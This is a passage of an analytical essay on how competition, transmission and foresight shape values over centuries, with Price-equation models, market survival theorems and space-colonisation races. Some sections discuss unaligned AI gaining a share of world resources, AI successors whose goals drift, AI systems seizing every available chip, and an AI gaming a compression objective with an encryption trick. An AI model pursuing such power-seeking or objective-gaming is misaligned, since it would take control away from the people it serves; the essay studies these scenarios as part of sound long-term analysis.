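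The aims of Girard College changed because later judges applied later law to the will, and the judges of 1968 had grown up in a different society from those of 1844. Competition had little to do with the change, since no rival school had driven the college out of business or lured away its pupils. The trustees' long resistance is evidence for momentum, and so is the fact that Girard's money still pays for a boarding school for children from poor families. Judges have sometimes protected that purpose against the trustees, as in 2014, when one refused to let them suspend the boarding programme and the high school to save money.

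More precise wording would not have preserved the rest of Girard's plan. His will was already unusually detailed, and a clause has no effect until somebody applies it. A founder can choose the first trustees, but those trustees or the authorities choose the next ones, and he has no say in who becomes a judge a century later. Whether machines could enforce a founder's wishes more strictly is a separate question.

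Organisations also replace their people faster than families do. If trustees serve for ten years on average and each new set is 95% as committed to the founder's aims as the last, half the commitment is gone after about 135 years, compared with 340 for a family line. Organisations can offset this by recruiting people who already agree with them. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a study of police trainees in England which suggested that training strengthens values mainly in people who already hold them. But selective recruitment works only as long as enough such people exist outside the organisation and recruiters still want them.

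Written rules help later generations recover what earlier ones let lapse, as the Discalced Trinitarians did. But other friars had relaxed the order's rule even though they still had the text. Restoring the rule in practice required people who wanted to live by it and could train others to do the same.

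## When does each model predict drift?

A value gains ground when its holders outgrow everyone else and loses ground when their children or recruits drop it. George Price published an equation in 1970 that puts both effects on one scale. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

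Here $z$ is the trait we want to follow. For a value that people either hold or don't, $z=1$ for each holder and $z=0$ for everyone else. The average, $\bar z$, is then the share of the society that holds the value, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that share from one generation to the next. Each person's $w$ is the number of successors she leaves, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$.

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive if holders leave more successors than other people, and negative if they leave fewer. $\Delta z$ without the bar is the average $z of a person's successors minus her own $z$. If she holds the value and one in ten of her successors drops it, her $\Delta z$ is −0.1. $\mathrm{E}$ means an average over everybody, so $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ averages $\Delta z$ with more weight on people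 who leave many successors.

The covariance part is selection. The other part is change during transmission, which Frank stresses covers everything except selection, including conversion, copying error and lightning strikes. Under pure momentum, both parts are zero because holders of a value leave as many successors as anyone else and those successors keep the value.

The tribes from the earlier example illustrate the calculation if we treat each tribe as a single member. Their shares of self-sacrificing people are 0.8 and 0.2. The first tribe doubles in size ($w=2$) and the other stays the same size ($w=1$), so $\bar w$ is 1.5. The average of $w$ times $z$ is 0.9 and the product of the averages is 0.75, so the covariance is 0.15. Dividing by 1.5 gives a gain of 10 percentage points from selection between tribes. The share of selfish people also rises within each tribe, which reduces the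 gain by 1.5 points and leaves a total rise from 50% to about 58%. This reduction comes from selection between individuals, and it counts as transmission only because the tribe is the unit. A "transmission" figure for whole countries or religions may therefore include a good deal of competition among the people in them.

The results also depend on who counts as a successor. Beheim and Baldini (2012), in *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change*, point out that treating each survivor as her own descendant recovers Price's equation. An adult's change of mind then counts as transmission. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, counts the people who learn from someone as her successors, so the copying of admired people counts as selection. Nettle's choice fits the broad sense of selection better, but either works if used consistently.

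Luck can affect both parts. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* (2022) labels them *selective* and *stochastic*, but the labels are misleading. The stochastic part includes deliberate conversion, which isn't random, and if a fever happens to kill the holders of one value, their deaths produce a covariance that looks exactly like selection.

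Critics complain that the equation is a tautology, like the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, but he thinks that rewriting a total as two meaningful parts can still teach us something. That seems right for explaining the past. The critics have a point about forecasting, though, because the equation doesn't limit what $w$ and $\Delta z$ will be next time, so a forecast needs assumptions about growth and retention.

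### A value that grows but loses some of its children

Suppose a share $p$ of a society holds a value. Holders have $1+s$ children for every child that other people have. (This $s$ includes all the children they raise, whereas the odds formula included only those who keep the value.) A fraction $r$ of the holders' children keep the value, the rest give it up, and nobody converts to the value.

For each adult in the old generation, holders contribute $p(1+s)$ children and everyone else contributes $1-p$. These add up to $1+sp$. Of the holders' children, $r(1+s)p$ keep the value, so its share in the next generation is

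$$p' = \frac{r(1+s)\,p}{1+sp}.$$

The value spreads if $p'$ is larger than $p$, which happens when $r(1+s) > 1+sp$. While the value is rare, $sp$ is close to zero and the condition is simply

$$r(1+s) > 1.$$

With 95% retention, a rare value needs a growth advantage of about 5.3% per generation to break even. At $s=3\%$, $r(1+s)$ is 0.9785, so the value becomes half as common in about 32 generations, or 800 years. At $s=6\%$, $r(1+s)$ is 1.007, so the value becomes more common.

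But it doesn't take over. As the value spreads, its holders make up more of the population that they are outgrowing, so their lead over the average shrinks. They still lose 5% of their children in every generation. Growth stops at the share $p^*$ where $1+sp^* = r(1+s)$, and solving for that share gives

$$p^* = \frac{r(1+s)-1}{s} = \frac{0.007}{0.06} \approx 12\%.$$

Price's equation gives the same answer. If we leave out the common divisor $1+sp$, selection adds $s\,p(1-p)$ and transmission removes $(1-r)(1+s)\,p$. When $p$ is 12%, the two terms are each about 0.6 percentage points per generation. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes this kind of equilibrium as "a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay".

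The resting point is very sensitive to retention. With the same 6% advantage, it is 12% of the population at 95% retention, 82% at 99% and everybody at 100%. This sensitivity matters in a dispute about family size. According to the review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), a preference for large families inevitably takes over in the model in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) if parents pass it on with high fidelity. Some people have concluded that the world's population must eventually grow again. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, partly because transmission is imperfect, in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022).

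Recruitment matters about as much as retention. If 1% of other people's children adopt the value each generation, the resting point in the 6% example rises from 12% to 38%. The formula also holds $r$ constant, but in Bisin and Verdier's model parents put more effort into teaching their value when it is rare.

A value's share of the population can approach equilibrium extremely slowly. In the 6% example without converts, a value held by 1% of the population takes about 114 generations (roughly 2,800 years) to reach 2%. Starting at 80%, the same value falls to 40% in about 27 generations (roughly 670 years). A historian who saw that decline might well conclude that the value was bad for its holders, even though they had larger families throughout.

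Beheim and Baldini's simulated island shows a similar balance, with adults as well as children changing beliefs. About a thousand settlers arrive, and roughly a fifth of them follow Snoobism, an invented creed that favours large families and safe, frugal living. A census every five years records everyone's parents and beliefs. The Snoobs have more children and lower death rates, and their children reliably start out as Snoobs. Yet the creed stays at 20–25% of the population for a century, because many more people abandon it than adopt it. Someone who saw only the totals for that century would take the creed for a textbook case of momentum. Later, more people adopt the creed than abandon it, and by the end of 270 years nearly everyone is a Snoob. This reversal comes from conformity, since the simulated islanders tend to adopt whatever is common.

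### Four conditions

Selection and momentum make similar forecasts in some conditions and opposite forecasts in others. In the table, strong competition means a growth advantage of 20% per generation and weak competition means 2%. Faithful transmission means 99% retention and unfaithful transmission means 90%. The "favoured value" is the one whose holders have the growth advantage. As before, nobody converts to it.

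| Competition | Transmission | Selection predicts | Momentum predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Faithful | Large drift: the favoured value goes from 1% to half in about 700 years and levels off at 94% | Little drift, because successors keep even costly values |
| Strong | Unfaithful | Drift, but the favoured value levels off at 40% | Present values fade, with no forecast of what replaces them |
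| Weak | Faithful | Hardly any drift for centuries; the favoured value levels off at 49% after millennia | Little drift |
| Weak | Unfaithful | The favoured value dies out if it starts rare, and persuasion and chance steer the drift | Present values fade, with no forecast of what replaces them |

Over a few centuries, the models' predictions differ most when competition is strong and transmission is faithful. If the rates stay constant, the arithmetic supports the selection model, so a defender of momentum has to argue that the rates will change. The losing group might win more converts as it shrinks, or use its remaining influence to restrain the competition, for instance by law. When competition is weak and transmission is faithful, five centuries of stability would be no evidence for either model, since both predict it.

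### Changing environments and few cultures

A changing environment alters $w$. A martial creed, for example, may help its holders in a century of war and harm them in a century of peace. Suppose the ratio of holders to non-holders is multiplied by 1.2 in one generation, by 0.8 in the next, and so on alternately. The two changes average zero, but $1.2\times0.8$ is 0.96, so the ratio falls by 4% every two generations and by about a third over twenty. Under selection, variable conditions therefore favour values that do fairly well in all of them over values that do very well in only some.

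The two models also make different predictions after a lasting change in conditions. If conditions have been steady for a long time, selection may already be complete, in which case both models predict that values will stay as they are. After the change, selection predicts that values will move toward those the new conditions favor, with a delay that depends on $s$, while momentum predicts that people will keep values that are no longer advantageous. But the new conditions may also change people's minds directly. Beheim and Baldini suggest that hard times could make the thrifty habits and mutual support of the Snoobs more appealing, in which case the creed would spread by conversion.

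Chance matters more when there are fewer independent cases. If each generation's values are like random draws from those of the last, then in a town of 1,000 adults where 10% hold a value, luck alone will typically move that share by about one percentage point per generation. A 2% growth advantage adds only about 0.2 points. But because the advantage always acts in the same direction, its accumulated effect matches that of luck after about 28 generations, or 700 years. In a population of a million, selection has about six times the effect of luck from the first generation.

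Chance can matter even in a world of billions, because people who share schools, media and fashions may change their values together. The effect of chance then depends on the number of separate cultures. If the share of people who hold a value drifts by ten percentage points a century in each culture, the average of a hundred equally large cultures will typically move by one point, and the average of four by five. Having fewer cultures also leaves less variation for selection to act on. With only one culture, there is no selection between cultures, only competition within it. Hanson thinks the modern world has gone some way in this direction.

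### Telling the causes apart

You can't tell what caused a trend in values from the trend alone. Nettle simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five people in the previous generation. In one population, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, who copied them without bias. In another, learners picked teachers at random but filled gaps in their memory with something more predictable. In the third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that songs got simpler despite selection for complexity. The curves of song complexity over time look almost identical for all three populations.

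To show selection, we therefore need to know how many successors the holders of each value left. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this, using surveys from 78 countries. On a 100-point scale of support for women's equality in work, education and politics, the average adult went from 52.7 in 1995 to 55.2 in 2022. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the population, the average would have reached 57.0. So changes within countries added about 4.3 points, and faster population growth in less egalitarian countries subtracted about 1.8. These estimates are uncertain by about plus or minus two points, and the study doesn't show that attitudes caused the population growth. We also can't treat the 4.3 points as pure conversion. Less egalitarian women tend to have more children than other women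 in the same country, so selection probably operated within countries too.

Even a measured advantage may be caused by something other than the value. Snoobs died less often partly because their high birth rate made them younger on average. Beheim and Baldini want researchers to speak of selection only when they have evidence that the trait helps cause its holders' success. That evidence would be stronger if holders had the advantage over non-holders of the same age and income, and if the same advantage appeared in unrelated places.

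The speed of a change is another clue to its cause. For a value to go from 20% to 80% of a society in one generation, each holder would need to leave, on average, sixteen times as many successors as each non-holder. Birth rates don't differ by nearly that much, so a change of that size must involve conversion, conquest or migration. Panel surveys show conversion more directly, when people's answers change and stay changed. Without surveys, one can look for change within a single generation, in shrinking groups as well as growing ones. It also matters whether the converts mostly copied the rich and victorious, which would point to selection, or adopted the value just as readily from the poor and defeated.

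Random drift has no preferred direction. Isolated groups in similar conditions should drift apart, and small groups should swing more widely than large ones. The odds against twelve isolated societies all moving the same way by chance are about 2,000 to 1. Societies that trade or share missionaries don't count as separate cases. Even ruling out chance doesn't establish selection, because Nettle's forgetful singers would also all move the same way.

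Momentum is the hardest of these to demonstrate because the evidence for it is that little changed. A steady share isn't enough, as the Snoobs' first century shows. The strongest evidence would be a value that disadvantages its holders in some way, survives a change in the conditions that once rewarded it, and is abandoned or adopted by few people in the meantime. If many people abandon the value and as many adopt it, it lasts because newcomers keep finding it persuasive, and its future depends on whether they still do.

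Nettle's more basic worry is that some values may have no successors to count. Two people who argue about politics for years change each other's minds, and neither is the ancestor of the other's opinion. He lists moral and political views among the things that can shift this way throughout life. The panel studies suggest that lasting shifts are less common among adults than he implies, but his worry is a good reason to trust these tests more for a religion learned in childhood than for an opinion that adults keep debating.

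Most historical cases have far less data than required. Beheim and Baldini doubt that any real population has records as good as their simulated island's, and historians of medieval orders have much less evidence. If one of the three Trinitarian branches had been chosen at random to survive, the strict branch would still have had a one in three chance.

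## If every agent planned far ahead, would competition still favour some values?

The arithmetic so far has treated a value's growth advantage as fixed. But a friar who saw that ransoms slowed his order's growth could stop paying them, spend the money on expansion, and go back to freeing captives once his order was the richest in Christendom. If the holders of every value planned like this, they would all grow at about the same rate, and selection would have no differences to act on.

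Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that the long-run future will look something like this. He was answering people who expect competition to strip away empathy and leave only self-interest. His argument is about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues aims, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. It has four steps:

1. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they want the future to contain. A woman who wants a universe full of happy people needs resources as much as a man who wants a universe full of copies of himself.
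2. Agents who plan far enough ahead will see this and act on it. The woman won't spend everything on making people happy now while the man expands unchecked. She will expand too, or join with others to stop him, and use her share later.
3. Selection depends only on what agents do. If the two of them expand in the same way, neither outgrows the other, and competition doesn't favour his ends over hers.
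4. Agents still differ in how much they care about the distant future, and this does affect what they do. So competition continues to favour patience.

In terms of Price's equation, the covariance between holding a value and leaving successors falls to zero for every value except patience and any values correlated with it. People dispute whether agents with different ends would behave identically. To do so, they would have to be able to postpone their ends and trust whoever carries them out later.

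History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. One is that animals, including humans, rarely reason backwards from a distant outcome. They follow drives for food, sex and status, so evolution could only get them to multiply by giving them drives that lead to it. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want to expand only as a means to something else struggle to do so without compromising their values. The other explanation is that people can extend their influence only by making very inaccurate copies of themselves. For example, a foundation has to hire from the general population, and its staff's values gradually pull it toward what that population wants.

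Both explanations are plausible, but they also limit what we can conclude from the argument. Christiano expects machine intelligence to change the situation, because the makers of a machine might be able to choose its values directly. We can infer little from the forecast about any century in which most of the power belongs to people who have ordinary foresight and can't directly choose their children's values.

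An agent can do well because it wants things that lead to growth or because it plans well, and each can partly substitute for the other. If early AI systems are about as short-sighted as people, competition will at first sort them mostly by what they want, and only later by how well they plan. The fewer generations that pass before good planners appear, the less their original values will have eroded.

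### How much patience is worth

Christiano gives examples of patience from finance, family life and politics. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. Citizens who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence for that rather than to win this year's fights. He thinks that if selection works efficiently, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then. Preferences about one's own life would lose out to preferences about what society is like in the long run.

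Economists have proved a version of the claim for investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which traders survive in a market and which dwindle to nothing. They found that when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, a trader's survival depends only on how accurate her beliefs are and on her *discount factor*, the weight she gives to next year's enjoyment relative to this year's. Her attitude to risk makes no difference.

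*The Market Organism* (2006), a draft by the same economists, contains a formula that lets us calculate how fast this happens. Suppose two traders, A and B, have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If their discount factors are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the ratio of their consumption after $t$ years is

$$\frac{c_A(t)}{c_B(t)} = k\left(\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\right)^t,$$

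where $k$ depends on how rich each was at the start. Traders of this kind spend a fraction $1-\beta$ of their wealth every year and invest the rest. With discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, A spends 3% and B spends 4%. They earn the same returns, so A's wealth relative to B's grows by a factor of $0.97/0.96 \approx 1.0104$ a year and doubles about every 67 years.

If A starts with 1% of the wealth, she will have half after about 440 years and 64% after 500. Over a 25-year generation, this small difference in patience gives her a growth advantage of about 30%, more than the 20% that counted as strong competition earlier.

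But mistaken beliefs can cancel out patience. Blume and Easley combine the two in a *survival index*,

$$S = \ln\beta - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of event $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability the trader gives it. The sum measures how far her beliefs are from the truth, and it is zero if they are exactly right. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually vanishes. Suppose A and B bet every year on a fair coin, and A, the patient one, believes it lands heads 60% of the time. Her index is about −0.051, B's is −0.041, and her wealth relative to his halves every 69 years. She breaks even if she believes the chance of heads is about 57%. So even among patient agents, this kind of competition would work against any value that depends on false beliefs, if its holders bet on them.

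The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and Blume and Easley warn that it may fail if resources grow too fast. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, for example, B's consumption could rise by about 1% a year while his share of the total shrank toward zero, so he would survive but have hardly any influence.

Incomplete markets are a more serious problem. Blume and Easley show that without complete markets, a trader's payoff function, which describes how much she gains from different amounts of consumption, can affect whether she survives. In *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, Coury and Sciubba (2009) construct economies in which traders who are both impatient and wrong survive, and their errors keep affecting prices. A trader with accurate beliefs takes wealth from a mistaken one by betting against him, so if nobody offers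 the bet, the mistaken trader keeps his money. Impatience can be harmless for a similar reason. An impatient heir can't squander the family estate if the law forbids him to sell or mortgage it.

The markets that matter for values are very incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a contract that pays out if her great-grandchildren stay Catholic. The traders in these models also live forever, and nobody robs or overthrows them. So the theorem supports Christiano's claim about patience where property is secure and stays under the control of its owner or someone with exactly the same aims.

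Selection could favour patience without favouring kindness. Some people who care about the year 3000 want everyone to flourish, while others want their own dynasty or church to rule. Christiano treats the content of humanity's long-term preferences as an empirical question that he isn't well placed to answer, but his impression is that they resemble people's stated moral views. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future based on everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he is drawing mostly on academics and intellectuals. They may be a poor guide to the people this kind of selection would favour. Those people could just as well be patriarchs with many heirs and firm ideas about what the heirs should believe.

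### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later applied the idea to competition with AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose that unaligned AI, which has aims its makers didn't intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans should then expect to have 99% of the influence over the future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry all hundred parties should expect equal shares.

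The strategy-stealing argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

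Taylor's result assumes that the players' shares always add up to the same total, so it doesn't cover a contest in which one side can threaten to destroy what the other wants. Christiano describes other exceptions. Humans can't copy a strategy that relies on delegating to capable AI systems unless they can build systems that serve human aims. Even if they know how, some may not bother, or may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea. That system's values then gain influence for reasons unrelated to how well it competes. Finally, people who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it, so AI systems that care more would gain a one-time advantage.

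The computer engineer Wei Dai thought Christiano was taking that advantage too lightly. If we would wish, on reflection, that we had cared more about the distant future, a one-time loss could deprive us of much of what we would have valued. He also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that deferred to its owner's short-term wishes might preserve his mistakes, while a rival that planned for itself would exploit them. Christiano replied that he had in mind wishes such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than detailed instructions to start a car company. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier, much narrower examples of short-term preferences.

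Dai's objection is a good one, and it applies beyond AI. Agents with equal resources can differ greatly in skill. A kingdom of farmers may understand exactly how nomad cavalry defeats it and still be unable to raise cavalry of its own. The symmetry argument gets stronger as such differences shrink, which might happen if everyone could buy the same planning machines.

### Agents who don't check their successors

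Copying a winning strategy only helps an agent if whoever later uses the resources it gains still wants the same things. The pseudonymous writer interstice argues that making sure of this puts an agent at a disadvantage, and that competition will favour agents that don't do it. An agent that wants power only for successors that share its values has to check each one before handing over control, while an agent content for any capable successor to take over can skip the check and move faster.

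Some people already give up knowledge or wealth to protect their present values. Religious believers may avoid learning things that could shake their faith, and donors may give money away while they are young because they fear losing the desire to. Interstice also mentions colonies that broke away and later became very powerful, which extended the parent country's influence even though it had lost control.

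Competition also favours faithfulness, as interstice acknowledges, because agents who make successors like themselves will have more descendants like themselves. So it should favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness, which depends on the circumstances. Haste helps most near a frontier, where agents can grab unclaimed resources or exploit a new kind of technology. The novelty also makes successors harder to check. Where everything has an owner, the average agent can only replace itself, so reckless expansion gains much less.

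Recklessness can spread in this way only if successors inherit it. Suppose careful agents multiply by 1.9 in each generation and their successors all stay careful, while reckless agents multiply by 2. If a fraction $r$ of the reckless agents' successors are also reckless, the number of reckless agents multiplies by $2r$, which exceeds 1.9 only if $r$ is above 95%. But an agent that doesn't check what its successors want can't be sure that they will share its indifference. Interstice's argument therefore works only if indifference is easier to pass on than other values. It might be, since many kinds of successor would satisfy an indifferent agent, but that isn't obvious. Even if the reckless agents die out, they will have left successors with new and varied values, and competition can select among those.

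Defenders of stable values often reply that machines can copy themselves perfectly. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in living things, but interstice is mainly worried about redesign. If a system builds a more capable successor with a different architecture, copying over the component labelled "goals" doesn't guarantee that the successor will pursue them in the same way. Nobody knows how much work it would take to check this, though systems that are better at design might also be better at checking.

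As historical evidence, interstice notes that today's most powerful societies aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe. This suggests that rigid control has disadvantages, but there are few such societies and they differ in many other ways. The essay gives at least a 30% probability that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely, but this figure is not based on a calculation.

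Continued competition needn't drive everyone to the same values. Agents have to adapt largely to one another, so there may be many stable arrangements, and the starting point can affect which one a society reaches. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still have quirks inherited from distant ancestors. If interstice is right, founders could still influence the far future, although they couldn't rely on any particular value to last.

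### Ends that cannot wait

The friar who postpones his ransoms faces a simpler problem, which is that the captives will die. Suppose two orders each earn 5% a year on their endowments. One reinvests all of it, and the other spends a third of its income on ransoms, so its endowment grows by about 3.3% a year. After 500 years, the first order will be about 3,000 times as rich as the second, if we ignore the alms that ransoming attracted. Reinvesting everything is an excellent plan if the order aims to free as many captives as possible over all of history, but not if it aims to help people who are in captivity now, because it frees no one for 500 years.

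Prohibitions are even harder to postpone. A pacifist who fights until he has won, and only then becomes peaceful, has violated his pacifism. Christiano accepts that competition will weed out preferences about the near term. These include many duties and scruples as well as desires for selfish pleasure, so his argument gives much less reason to expect everyday morality to survive than long-term plans for the universe.

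*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) works out an extreme case in which spending on anything except expansion is fatal at the frontier. Colonists grow for a while at one "oasis", such as a star, and then launch seeds through space toward others. Their values vary, and whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights there.

Suppose a colony launches $N$ seeds and one in $A$ survives the trip, so the colony can expect to found $N/A$ new ones. If $N/A$ is 1,000 at the edge of settlement, some colonists can give up some of that growth to launch earlier or aim farther away, and so pull ahead of everyone else. Colonists who don't do the same are no longer at the edge. This continues until $N/A$ has fallen to one, when a typical colony launches a huge number of seeds and only one survives. The colonists still at the edge will then have given up all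 their surplus growth for speed, acting as if getting there first were all that mattered.

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that agents with other goals could keep up with almost no disadvantage. He imagined a race between Locusts, who care only about expanding, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can send out nearly identical probes with an extra instruction to start creating happy lives once the race is over. The instruction might add only a billionth to the data a probe already needs for navigation and manufacturing, and that data would be a small part of the probe's mass. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, which would matter far less than meteorites and uneven gaps between stars.

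In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the race. But the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so Shulman thinks the race will end. As the last oases fill up, there is less to gain from burning resources for extra speed, and the Eudaimonians can stop. The argument depends on the race ending, because if there were always more to win, they could never safely spend what they had gathered.

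Hanson agreed with much of this. He said patient agents who held much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unburned resources, but noted that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader asked whether colonists could defend an oasis without spending everything on weapons. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would help, and that a colony under threat could at least use up its resources quickly instead of making them last for trillions of years.

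How much selection occurs also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which allows many generations of competition. In its own model, settlers travel very long distances, so there are few generations and the expansion uses limited resources. But those settlers aren't trying to go as fast as possible, and competition among them might push them toward other strategies.

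Shulman's numbers are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing his conclusion. His choice of example matters more, because the Eudaimonians don't much care when the happy lives occur, and their values don't forbid the means of bringing them about. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler considers values less suited to expansion. He argues that some values favour expansion more than others, so the most powerful civilisations will tend to have the values that favour it most. For example, agents who would hate to cause "space pollution" will probably colonise less than agents who value spreading for its own sake.

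A reader of Buhler's essay proposed a test for how much such scruples matter. Suppose a civilisation can't reach the most advanced technology without creating minds that suffer. Civilisations that refuse will lose to those that do it, whether or not they mind. If there are several routes to the same technology, civilisations that refuse can take another one and lose little. So how strongly selection acts against a scruple depends on how many good alternatives it leaves open, which nobody can yet estimate for technologies this remote.

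Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is. He expects competition within a civilisation to matter much more than competition between civilisations, unless something fixes the civilisation's values early. One commenter thought both effects were weak, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more power-hungry than average. Buhler replied that selection for expansion has hardly begun, since nobody is racing to settle space yet. That is a fair answer, but it also means that present-day evidence can offer little support for his thesis.

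All of this assumes that nobody can stop the competition. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities that prevails in space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. If our descendants coordinate no better than this, selection will strongly influence who settles space.

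### Would we recognise the winners' values?

In 2021 Hanson expected that, if competition continued to shape values for long enough, our descendants would simply value having more descendants and would know this about themselves. He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*. He still thinks it makes sense for an agent to know somewhere inside itself that it wants long-run evolutionary success, but he thinks it makes less sense for the agent to announce this. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression.

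Agents also succeed by forming coalitions, and they declare values partly to show which coalition they belong to. This works only if different agents declare different values, and treating something as sacred has been a reliable way for people to do that. Hanson therefore expects evolved values to be less alien than he once thought.

This is less reassuring than it sounds if we judge values by conduct, because an agent that professes justice but always does whatever maximises its number of descendants in fact values descendants. Hanson adds, though, that agents can't act very differently from the values they profess if others can watch them closely, since they would look like hypocrites. One of his readers raised a different problem, which is what exactly these agents want to reproduce. Few people would be pleased to have a million children if the children were mindless frogs. A desire for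 descendants has to include some idea of what counts as a descendant, and that idea is itself a value that can vary.

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more optimistic response to the fear that fierce competition among trillions of AI systems would turn them all into identical resource-grabbers. He pointed out that plankton have competed for aeons in a nearly uniform ocean without one super-plankton replacing the rest. Part of the reason is *frequency-dependent selection*: when one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Organisms also have limited energy, so they can't be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others.

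The plankton are good evidence that competition can preserve variety. They are weaker evidence that it preserves any particular value, because an ocean can contain thousands of species in every age even if nearly all of them are replaced from one age to the next.

Millidge's more important claim is that competition produced human kindness in the first place. A group that cooperates beats isolated individuals, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at cheats. Societies then developed ideas such as honour, justice and charity, which help strangers to cooperate. He thinks similar pressures could give AI systems values that we would recognise, provided that:

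- many agents have roughly equal power;
- they can gain from trade;
- they can detect and punish cheating;
- they remember each other's conduct and can communicate well;
- they can't cheaply calculate, in every case, whether cheating would pay.

Millidge includes the condition about calculation because he sees moral rules as shortcuts. "Thou shalt not steal" saves people from working out each time whether they would get away with stealing. He acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the conditions. Some may become much more powerful than the rest, merge with one another, or be able to do the calculation. If they could read each other's minds, they might cooperate so reliably that they had no use for values that exist to deter cheats.

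Several critics replied that he had explained cooperation but not the values people care about. Someone who keeps a promise because it benefits them will break it when it no longer does. One critic observed that people drop useful habits all the time without regret, for example when they switch to a better appointment calendar. Friendship in the ordinary sense means caring about the friend for his own sake. Another critic compared a world of cooperating machines to one containing only corporations. Corporations have reputations and make agreements, but nobody thinks such a world would be good for its own sake.

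A value can also help an agent compete without being the one that helps most. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI built to find better ways of compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that it could compress far more by setting up a device to encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. One of Millidge's critics made the same point about affection and play. These helped our ancestors compete, but an AI might gain much more by running copies of itself on every chip it could get. Others doubted that evolution had only one way to make a cooperative animal. A different social species might have drives as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

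Millidge conceded much of this. He agreed that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness, and claimed only that it can, and did in human evolution. He still thinks cooperation is a common outcome, but accepts that it needn't include humans or resemble what we call good. His condition about equal power suggests why it might not. People have often cooperated with others who could help or hurt them, but one critic called their treatment of weaker animals "not encouraging".

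## Where has competition changed values in the past?

Few people in history had the foresight that Christiano's argument requires, so if competition favours some values over others, we should find examples in the past. A convincing example needs a contest that one side won and a change in what people cared about, not just in how they got their food or organised their armies. Archaeologists can often work out who won, but motives are much harder to establish.

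### Farming

About 9,000 years ago, people lived in a farming village at Jarmo, in what is now northern Iraq. According to *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution*, they processed seeds with much the same technology as the gatherers before them, but they no longer moved with the seasons. The first Mesopotamian states appeared about 3,500 years later. By modern times, nearly everyone lived by farming.

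Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* cites research which found that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. He argues that farming spread anyway because it produced more food from the same land, so farming communities outnumbered foraging bands and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

A sickly population can still leave more successors than a healthy one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that foraging couples raise an average of two children to adulthood and farming couples raise 2.2. Farmers would then go from 1% of a region's people to half in about 1,200 years. They also couldn't easily return to foraging. Once a valley holds ten times as many people as foraging could feed, nine in ten would have to leave or starve before the rest could live as their ancestors did.

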